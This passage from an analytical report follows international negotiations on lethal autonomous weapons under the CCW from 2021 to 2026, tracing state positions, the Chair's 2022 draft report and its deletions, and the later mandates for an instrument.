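Moyes told delegates that by the end of 2021 a clear majority of states supported the two-tier approach, including some that preferred a policy document to a treaty. These states broadly agreed that weapons without sufficient control or predictability were unacceptable, and that a commander needed limits on area and duration to judge the outcome of an attack. He thought most delegations would struggle to reject this honestly "if they could escape their political anxieties". Stop Killer Robots also saw considerable overlap and thought the main difference was legal form.

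The munition example suggests that states also disagree about substance. They would all ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully, but they do not agree on which weapons those are. Boulanin divides the proposals by whether their sponsors think existing IHL is sufficient. The six states and the United Kingdom think it is, so for them the first tier largely restates the law. The other sponsors want new limits, partly for ethical reasons.

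Both voluntary proposals address ethics, although many delegations complained that it was missing. The six states recommend independent ethics reviews, and the United Kingdom wanted to deal with ethical concerns at each stage of a weapon's life so that ethics would not become an "intangible catch-all". But neither proposal would ban a weapon on ethical grounds if its use were lawful. Chile and Mexico, in a joint statement, asked for attention to how different forms of discrimination combine, and noted that the UN's special rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities had recently taken up autonomous weapons. The roadmap partly addresses this by recognising that data can introduce gender and racial bias into a weapon.

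None of the four papers contains a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended one in *Autonomous weapons*, its statement for the session, and Moyes urged states to give the issue more thought. Boulanin lists Argentina and Palestine among the states that have recommended such a ban, but the roadmap those two co-sponsored does not include it. The ICRC also responded to the argument that there was too little evidence of harm to justify new rules. It pointed out that landmines also strike without the user choosing the specific target or the moment, and that CCW states had restricted them in 1980 and again in 1996.

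Palestine argued most strongly against voluntary measures. It noted that the states offering good practices were themselves exploring how to use AI in the critical functions of weapons, and it feared that the global north would develop such weapons and test them in the global south. It said that national rules would differ between countries, and that anything short of a treaty might look like an achievement without controlling the weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 70 CCW parties in favour of negotiating a treaty, a little over half of the members, though the count relies partly on joint statements.

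The six states thought it premature to choose a treaty before agreeing on its content. In July, the head of the US delegation repeatedly said that "form should follow function". Spain suggested putting parts of the six-state paper into the proposed protocol. The roadmap's sponsors had already begun to do this with the design rules in paragraph 23.

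## From the Chair's questions in March to the July report and later talks

In March, Ambassador Damico gave delegations a non-paper, an unofficial and non-binding document, with questions to discuss, and left a draft outcome for later. Reaching Critical Will lists the non-paper among the session's conference documents, and Acheson describes it as a set of guiding questions, which a few delegations welcomed. States' proposals remained the basis for the talks until Damico presented a draft report in July.

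### Three online meetings in the spring

Between the two sessions, Damico held three informal online meetings. Delegations discussed challenges in applying international law, possible prohibitions and regulations, and legal reviews on 26 and 27 April; human control, ethics and accountability on 1 and 3 June; and risks and good practices on 27 and 29 June. The fullest accounts are again the bulletins of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, on which Iwamoto's summary relies.

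In April, states mainly argued about what the Group should do first. Acheson (2022), in *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward*, reports that Australia called the six-state paper on good practices a "realistic deliverable" for the year. France agreed that states could adopt a code of conduct in 2022. Ireland was willing to work on codes of conduct only after states had agreed on a framework of prohibitions and regulations. Panama asked what the good practices would be based on, since the states developing these weapons said the weapons did not yet exist. The Philippines suggested that Damico "marry" the two approaches, taking elements from each and naming a treaty as the final goal.

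The United States weakened Panama's objection somewhat in June by saying that weapons that select and engage targets already exist and that nobody calls them unethical. The ICRC answered that systems that shoot down missiles differ from those that select people as targets. If so, experience with missile defence may offer little guidance on the weapons that worry treaty supporters most.

The United Kingdom questioned the idea of a ban itself, asking which features of a weapon, as opposed to its autonomous functions, would automatically violate IHL. New Zealand replied with the example of the Claymore, an explosive device that the Mine Ban Treaty allows only if a person detonates it on command. States can therefore ban one way of using a weapon without banning the weapon. New Zealand added that software can change how an autonomous weapon operates. That supports the comparison but also limits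 it, because an inspector may not be able to see which mode a drone's software will use in combat.

Both camps accepted legal reviews but disagreed about how much the reviews could achieve. Supporters of voluntary measures treated a state's own review as the final test of whether a weapon was acceptable. Argentina pointed out that importing countries are less able to evaluate weapons than the countries that make them, and wanted a treaty to standardise the reviews. Austria asked whether a weapon that begins to function differently after its review would need another review.

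*Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2022) reports that in early June Switzerland asked why the six states' rules on unlawful weapons dealt with design more than use. A weapon can become indiscriminate in the confusion of battle whatever its designers intended. The United States replied that any weapon can be misused and that these rules concerned weapons unlawful by nature. Ireland then asked why the same rules could not form the basis of general prohibitions in a treaty. The United States said accidents that kill civilians were "sometimes tragic and unavoidable" and did not necessarily violate IHL.

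States divided in a similar way over ethics. France, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States argued that IHL already contains ethics and that the Group should not discuss it separately. Switzerland agreed that the law incorporates ethics, but wanted new rules for concerns that existing law does not cover, such as machines selecting targets without sufficient human control. If IHL settles the ethical question, a weapon that an army can use lawfully needs no further ban. The Philippines, by contrast, held that machines should not replace people in decisions to use force, and considered this principle more fundamental than law.

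At the last meeting the two camps disagreed about where the risks come from. The ICRC traced them to the way autonomous weapons work, because the user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike and so has difficulty anticipating and controlling the effects. The United States did not accept that the weapons are inherently problematic. The United Kingdom said the Group had paid too little attention to the risks of excessive regulation, which could stop AI from helping armed forces to apply IHL.

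Delegations moved somewhat on the way forward. Varella and Pytlak (2022), in *Building a foundation to protect humanity*, report that the United States did not see good practices as the whole solution and wanted to build agreement "brick by brick". The Philippines suggested annexing voluntary measures to a treaty, and the Netherlands announced that it now supported the two-tier approach. But the United States complained of low energy and participation, and objected that other delegations did not want to give its proposal precedence. The Philippines replied that some states lacked the capacity to take part fully in informal talks and that written submissions were a better measure of their interest.

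### New papers and Russia's case against new rules

By the start of the July session, China, Russia, a group of seven European states and the sponsors of a draft protocol had each submitted a paper. The United Nations report also lists elements for a treaty from Chile and Mexico and a paper from the Non-Aligned Movement.

The European group proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features. China proposed to ban weapons with five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and evolve through learning in ways people do not expect. Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality would leave non-lethal weapons unregulated. China replied that the five features had to be taken together, but this makes the ban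 even narrower, because a weapon with only four of them would not be covered.

The draft protocol turned much of the March roadmap into treaty language. Most of the roadmap's sponsors, though not Palestine, also sponsored the protocol, and Ecuador and El Salvador joined them. Article 3 of the official text, the United Nations' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), prohibits autonomous weapons designed to attack "outside meaningful human control", whereas the roadmap's list of prohibitions had referred to a responsible chain of command. States would also have to keep biased data sets out of weapon systems, review weapons that change through self-learning, and report every year on their compliance. The sponsors kept the roadmap's ambiguous "and" between the two grounds for prohibition.

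Russia made the fullest case that existing law is enough. It argued that nothing in IHL, human rights or the principles of humanity makes autonomous weapons so unusual that they require the "imposition of restrictive regimes" (Acheson, 2022, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*). It said the same of the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that protects people in cases no treaty covers. Russia concluded that IHL applies to these weapons and needs no modernising.

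Iwamoto reports that Russia thought states needed some human control to comply with existing law, and that commanders should have ways to intervene, including by deactivating a weapon partly or fully. But Russia wanted each state to decide on the form of control. It said that the person who orders a weapon's use is responsible for the result. It also claimed that the weapons could reduce harm because they do not make human mistakes or act on emotion or prejudice. Russia ended its paper by supporting voluntary exchanges of experience and good practice.

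Cuba found this position contradictory because Russia defined an autonomous weapon as one that operates without any human involvement, yet held a human accountable for what it does. Russia could answer that the person is responsible for ordering the weapon's use, but that would not settle what the person must know about the target when giving the order. Cuba also objected that Russia had left out the state's responsibility for what its forces do, and Russia replied that it was not trying to evade it.

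On 26 July Russia told supporters of the two-tier approach that it could not imagine a state deliberately developing a weapon to harm civilians, and asked why the approach should apply only to autonomous weapons. Russia's first point is a fair criticism of bans that only repeat IHL. Ireland, which wanted more regulation, also warned against concluding merely that "weapons that are illegal are illegal" (Acheson, 2022, *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems*). But Russia's point does not address weapons that hit civilians because their software fails. Its question is easier to answer, since each CCW protocol already deals with one kind of weapon.

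### Damico's draft and the report the Group adopted

Damico's draft report contained six substantive paragraphs, 17 to 22, which delegations debated on 27 and 28 July. He took much of the wording from ideas the sponsors of voluntary measures had already put forward. Paragraph 17, for example, resembled two of the six states' design rules but also covered possession and use. The table compares Iwamoto's translation of these paragraphs with the report the Group adopted on 29 July.

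| Draft paragraph | What Damico proposed | Closest text in the adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | States must not possess, develop, deploy or use weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate or control as IHL requires, or that carry out attacks for which no human command is responsible | A reminder that the right to choose means of warfare is "not unlimited" |
| 18 | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale; informed operators who can control the use of force; risk assessments; measures against bias | None |
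| 19 | Compliance with IHL requires human judgement in good faith and operators who can decide on and control the use of force; people remain accountable | People who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL |
| 20 | States are responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons, including acts by their armed forces | The general rule on state responsibility, almost unchanged |
| 21 | States must review the legality of new weapons | None |
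| 22 | A list of subjects that future measures should address, including prohibitions, accountability and good practices | A list of the kinds of proposal states had made |

The ICRC thought the draft reflected important common ground, especially in recognising that complying with the law requires human judgement and control suited to the context. Delegations still proposed changes. On paragraph 17, Russia considered any attempt to ban weapons premature. Japan wanted to agree on rules for use before discussing possession and development, while Argentina wanted to add acquisition and transfer. Chile and Mexico proposed a further ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

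Paragraph 18 concerned when a person has to exercise judgement. Damico's text referred to decisions in the circumstances of a weapon's use. The United States wanted it to refer to the planning and conduct of attacks, because commanders make many decisions before a weapon is in use. The US wording could give more weight to a judgement made before launch when a drone searches for targets for hours. China wanted the rules to take account of national circumstances such as technical development, and Russia wanted states to have discretion over how they maintain control.

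Supporters of stronger rules also wanted to cut parts of the draft. Pakistan suggested deleting the passage on risk assessments, which it regarded as a national matter. It also wanted to remove paragraph 21 because the paragraph only repeated existing texts on legal review. Chile and Mexico agreed to remove it unless the Group added details, such as tests of reliability and predictability. They also wanted to remove "good faith" from paragraph 19, fearing the phrase could be read as limiting accountability. India proposed deleting paragraph 22 because states had not agreed on possible measures, but Uruguay wanted to keep it.

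Delegations also argued about whether the CCW was "the" appropriate forum for the issue or only "an" appropriate one. The United States and others accepted "an", which states had used in the 2019 guiding principles. Argentina, France, India and South Korea insisted on "the". The final report omitted the disputed sentence.

On Friday 29 July Damico met delegations bilaterally throughout the day. By the time the full Group resumed after 5 p.m. to consider the shortened text, it had lost most of its substance. Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*, blames "a tiny handful of states" for the deletions but does not say which states insisted on removing which paragraphs. Russia's and India's objections to the draft are on record, but the talks that produced the final text were private.

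Iwamoto writes that the Group deleted the entire content of paragraphs 17 to 22. This is a slight overstatement, because the sentence on state responsibility survived. But that sentence restates general international law, and the adopted report contains no specific prohibition of autonomous weapons, no limits on their use and no requirement of human judgement. Instead it lists five options that states had discussed, and a government could find its own position among them without conceding anything. The options were legally binding instruments within the CCW, a non-binding instrument, clarification of existing obligations, prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, and no further legal measures.

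The Group recommended nearly the same mandate for 2023, but it was now to "intensify" its consideration of proposals. Some states read this as a step towards negotiations. The Group could not agree on how long to meet. Germany proposed 20 days, with support from 14 other states, including the United States. Russia wanted 10, as did Chile, Mexico and Pakistan, although those three supported binding rules.

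### From the 70-state statement to the Seventh Review Conference

On 21 October 2022, 70 states presented a joint statement in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. They supported a two-tier approach based on compliance with IHL. The signatories included the United States and the other five sponsors of the good-practices paper, but not India, Israel or Russia. Stop Killer Robots' earlier count of 70 CCW parties in favour of a treaty is a separate figure. In November the United States still considered its good-practices proposal the best route to consensus. That month the CCW parties gave the Group ten days for 2023, in March and May (United Nations, 2023).

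In its 2023 report, the Group restored some of what it had removed a year earlier. According to Digital Watch, it concluded that states should limit targets and the duration and scope of operations, train operators, and not deploy systems that cannot comply with international law. In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the Group a new mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, by consensus and without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The General Assembly also took up the issue, adopting its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In May 2025 states held consultations in New York that were open to states outside the CCW.

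The Group held its final session under the new mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted a report. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Løvold called it "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Both support a treaty, and they differ partly in emphasis.

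The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with another procedural dispute. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a disagreement over observers' rights. Løvold also reports that a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the conference's midpoint. But Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and the United States also worked to weaken the text. In the early hours of 21 November, delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

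The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not decide its legal status. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that talks will continue until 2028. The 2022 mandate referred only to "possible measures", so the new wording is a small advance for treaty supporters, who had failed to get the word "instrument" into the mandate in 2021. But the parties will still need consensus to turn any text into a binding protocol.
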